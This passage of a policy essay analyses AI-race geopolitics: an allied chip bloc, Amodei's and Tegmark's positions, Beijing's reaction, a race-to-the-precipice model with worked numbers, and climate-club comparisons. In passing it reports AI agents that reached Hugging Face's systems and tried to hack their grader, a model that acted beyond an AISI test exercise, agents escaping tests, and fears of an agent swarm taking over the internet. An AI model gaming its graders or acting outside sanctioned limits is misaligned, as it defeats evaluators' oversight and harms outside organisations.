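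Joining under a safety rule would require less political change from an outsider than joining the entente. Amodei asked countries to support a strategy for promoting democracy, which a monarchy such as Saudi Arabia could hardly do with enthusiasm. But if the Saudi government wanted the chips enough, it could require its data centres to report large training runs and let inspectors in within a year or two. In principle, China could meet such a condition too.

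Somebody would have to check that members kept their promises. Atoms for Peace spread reactors and training before international inspection was fully developed, which left room for misuse such as India's 1974 nuclear test. Hosted access would be a safer first reward than chips for a country with a short record of compliance, because the supplier can withdraw it if an inspection goes badly.

The United States would also need to accept the rules before it could credibly require them of others. Its own pre-release testing of frontier models is still voluntary.

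### What if nobody can control the winner's AI?

Within days of the entente proposal, the physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), calling it a "suicide race". The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In his view neither side can win, because whoever builds AGI first brings disaster on both.

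Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente strategy, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety to win. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whichever side wins will probably lose control of what it builds.

The third step looks stronger now than it did in 2024. After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The incident weakens the claim that developers already know how to keep AGI under control, though it does not prove that AGI will escape.

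The first step is weaker because China might race whatever the West does, in which case Western restraint would only change who finishes first. Whether that matters depends on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule, a question one reader raised in a comment under Tegmark's essay. Someone who thinks the two are about equally bad, and that authoritarian rule is more likely, has reason to prefer Amodei's plan even if they accept most of what Tegmark says about control.

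Tegmark proposes instead to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, and to hold back AGI until its developer can give a numerical safety guarantee, as the maker of a jet engine must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately out of self-interest, then align them and press other countries to follow. This would also be a club, founded by the two rivals. It would be difficult to decide which models count as tools. Mythos 5 serves a specific and useful purpose by finding software flaws, but in AISI's tests it took actions outside the exercise that affected real organisations.

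### Sabotage

Even a bloc that could control its AI might not get to finish building it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, include missile strikes on data centres. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this standoff.

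Their objection applies to a bloc that seeks dominance. They also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI and to keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors, and allies could do both together. A secret allied project to build AI far beyond human ability might provoke an attack on a data centre, but joint work on sonar or shared export controls probably would not.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence has some value because it would slow both sides, but that sabotage is unlikely to stop progress permanently and risks military escalation. If developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike, which is much harder to carry out without starting a war.

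Suppose the bloc trained its most advanced model partly in Norway. An attack on the Norwegian site could draw in all of NATO, which might deter China or Russia from attacking it. But hosting the site would also make Norway a target because of a project that Washington controlled, which is close to what Snyder meant by entrapment. A Norwegian government considering such a data centre should ask who would decide what gets trained there.

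### Amodei's new position and Beijing's reply

By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted the democracies simply to scale quickly. He called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
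2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei kept the other half of the 2024 strategy. The essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

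Amodei wants China to slow down and export controls to continue, but these are hard to combine. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States is only seven or eight months ahead, it cannot take an extra year alone and stay in front. Either China has to slow down as well or export controls have to hold it back further. That is why he wants both, but the offer looks poor to Beijing, which would be agreeing to slow down while Washington continued to restrict its access to chips.

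China's first response was hostile. The commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Three Chinese researchers quoted by the Global Times, a state newspaper, argued that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This is a fair point about motive, since Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but it does not make the warning about safety wrong.

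Chinese leaders also worry about AI. In the same week, Chen Yixin, minister of state security, published an article listing six major risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either against China. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) adds that AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. From China's position, a programme that gives such a model to American companies and selected foreigners to repair their networks leaves Chinese networks exposed to it.

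Chen also warned that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to control technology and monopolise standards, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi had similarly asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In the same speech, he said that AI must always remain under human control, announced the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. An American-led bloc would therefore have to compete for members.

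*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) contrasts China's alarm about AI with its refusal to slow down. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think the refusal probably reflects the rivalry with Washington and is not permanent. They think China may change its position as its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If they are right, warnings about shared dangers could do more to persuade Beijing than a longer American lead.

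### A simple model of the race

Amodei's argument depends on the size of the lead and Tegmark's on how hard the competitors push each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put both into one mathematical model. Several teams race to build a transformative AI, and only the first to finish matters. The model uses these terms:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. The **lead** is the gap in capability between the first team and the second.
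- **Safety** is the share of possible precautions that a team takes, from 0 to 1. It equals the chance that the team's AI will not cause a disaster, so the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.
- **Enmity** is how much a team dislikes losing, from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. At 1, a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down. The winner is the team with the highest score after subtracting its safety from its capability. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

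safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its precautions to just under 0.2, which would give it almost a 20% chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, the chance of a safe outcome is 40%, but the leader's victory is worth only half as much to it as its own, which is equivalent to 20%, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with precautions of just under 0.3. Letting the leader win would then be worth only 25% to the second team, so it would overtake. The leader therefore stops at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

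The table applies the formula to several things a bloc might do. The numbers are invented and show only how the quantities interact.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Allies pool resources and double the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Pooling doubles the lead, but exclusion doubles enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
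| The excluded rival also catches up a little | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| No bloc, but a deal with the rival halves enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

A bloc makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving enmity, so a government should compare a bloc with what it could achieve by talking to its rival, as well as with doing nothing.

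The model assumes that every team has the same enmity, but only the second team's matters in this calculation, because that team decides whether to overtake. While the United States leads, safety therefore depends more on how China feels about an American victory than on the reverse. Beijing's complaints are thus relevant to the leader's own safety, whether or not they are fair.

The two situations with a 60% risk also differ in how much the rival expects to benefit from the leader's success. Without a bloc, it still expects some benefit. When enmity reaches 1, the rival expects none, so it has nothing to lose by wrecking the leader's project unless it fears retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect sabotage in the high-enmity case, even though the formula gives both cases the same chance of disaster.

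### What the model leaves out

Tegmark's objection does not fit the formula, which assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe given enough time. If nobody knows how to achieve a safety level above 0.3, the chance of disaster is at least 70% however long the lead. A lead would then help only if the leader used it to discover better methods of control.

The nearest competitor may also be inside the bloc. By mid-September, models from four American companies had overtaken Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model. Suppose the leading company is 0.4 ahead of China, with enmity of 0.5, but only 0.05 ahead of another American company, with enmity of 0.1. The American competitor constrains the leader more, so the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the risk rises from 20% to 50%. (The original model does not let enmity vary between competitors, but the reasoning is the same.) An agreement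 among American companies could therefore reduce the danger more than another round of chip controls. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer stayed out, nearly all of the risk would remain.

The same calculation applies to the middle powers. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool data and training to reach or even pass the frontier. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. A new competitor close behind the leader would add pressure to cut corners if it badly wanted to win, but very little if it was content for an ally to finish first. Decisions like the June order on Anthropic's models make allies less willing to accept that outcome.

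In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the danger increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A leader that discovers a rival just behind it will drop almost all its precautions. This is an argument for sharing safety methods and warnings more freely than capability scores. The argument is weaker in practice, because companies publish benchmark results anyway and a government that knows nothing about a rival may assume the worst.

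The model also has one finish line and one winner. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the "AI race" a misnomer because a race normally has a prize that only one side can enjoy. Many benefits of AI, such as better medicines, can be shared. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a small advantage would not lead to domination, finishing second is less disastrous than the race model implies, and both sides have less reason to take risks.

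Finally, the model assumes that precautions only slow development. Some do, but others also prevent failures that will lose a company customers, such as its agents regularly escaping from tests. Safety methods that cause less delay would reduce the danger without changing the lead or enmity, and allies can develop and publish them without excluding anyone.

### When penalties make a club grow

Both the entente and Chips for Peace assume that outsiders will eventually want to join. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied when countries join a coalition to cut emissions. Countries are tempted to let others pay for the cuts, since everyone benefits from them. Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his 15-region model of the world, no large coalition lasted without a tariff.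 Small tariffs brought in most regions at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but participation was much lower at $100.

A country joins when staying outside costs more than membership. Suppose membership would cost a country $6 billion a year, it exports $500 billion of goods, and a tariff costs it 3% of whatever it sells to members. Staying out costs it $3 billion if members buy a fifth of its exports and $12 billion if they buy four-fifths, so it joins once their share passes 40%. Each new member makes the club a bigger market and raises the cost of staying out, so a club that starts large enough can keep growing.

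A chip club could work similarly for a country that wants AI mainly for its economy. Such a country would lose a lot by staying out, because American-designed chips have few good substitutes. Countries do seem to want to join. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January, four months after Israel had bombed Doha. But countries give up little by joining a framework, and Nordhaus's results suggest that fewer would join if membership required expensive tests and foreign inspectors.

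The comparison breaks down when the prize is a military capability:

- **The members do not want everyone to join.** A climate club benefits from every new member, including the largest polluter. Military superiority disappears if the rival gets the same models, so the club cannot offer China full membership without giving up what it was for.
- **The penalty can wear out.** A tariff hurts for as long as a country trades with the members. A refusal to sell chips hurts until the country can make its own, and it gives the country a reason to start.
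- **Punishing outsiders costs the members money.** A tariff raises revenue for the government that imposes it. An export ban takes sales away from companies such as Nvidia and ASML, which then lobby for exceptions.
- **Security can outweigh any price.** A government that fears military defeat will pay far more than $12 billion a year to stay independent.

An arrangement could avoid some of these problems by separating the military benefits of AI from the civilian ones. Members could keep their military systems to themselves and offer civilian chips and hosted models to any country that accepted inspections and safety tests. Amodei's 2024 plan combined the two kinds of benefit, so a rival that joined would also be accepting military inferiority. Nuclear suppliers separated them fairly well by selling reactors under inspection without offering anyone a bomb. The two are harder to separate with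 AI, because a model that repairs a bank's software may also be able to attack a power grid.

### Signs that a bloc is helping or hindering

Nobody can measure enmity or see how the race would have gone without a bloc. An official can still watch for practical signs of how an arrangement affects safety coordination:

| What to watch | Sign that the bloc is helping | Sign that it is hindering | Position in early December 2026 |
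|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test results | Members learn of a danger early enough to change a release | Members wait for results or never see them | AISI lost early access to new American models in September and regained it in October |
| Use of the lead | Developers hold models back for safety work | A longer lead only produces faster releases | Company leaders have called for a slower pace, but no agreed limit exists |
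| Terms of entry | Any country can read the safety conditions and meet them | Entry depends on investment or political favour | Conditions on chip sales mostly concern theft and diversion |
| Members' own conduct | Members follow the rules they set for outsiders | The strongest member exempts itself | US pre-release testing is voluntary |
| Channels to rivals | Governments report incidents to each other during disputes | Contact stops when a dispute begins | The White House took steps in September towards an incident hotline with China |

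The most direct way to test the argument for a bloc is to examine how developers use their lead. If a longer lead gives them more time for safety, they should spend longer testing and fixing models when their nearest competitor is further behind. Export statistics cannot show whether they do, but an evaluator working inside a company could record how long each model spent in testing and whether anyone shortened the tests because of a competitor's release.

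Safety conditions for joining a bloc are easier to announce than to apply. Stronger evidence that they are applied would be a decision that went against a member's political interests, such as refusing chips to a wealthy partner that failed an inspection or supplying a country that often votes against Washington at the UN. If neither ever happens, admission probably doesn't depend on the safety conditions.

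The hotline, which Amodei welcomed in a note to his November essay, came in the same month that Beijing dismissed his plan as fearmongering. The two governments could evidently make some progress on incidents while disagreeing about pace and chips. The hotline's value will depend on whether officials use it. It would be a good sign if a government used it to report an accident that embarrassed that government, especially before the press had the story. If the governments used it only to make accusations about each other's models, each would have another reason to fear losing the race.
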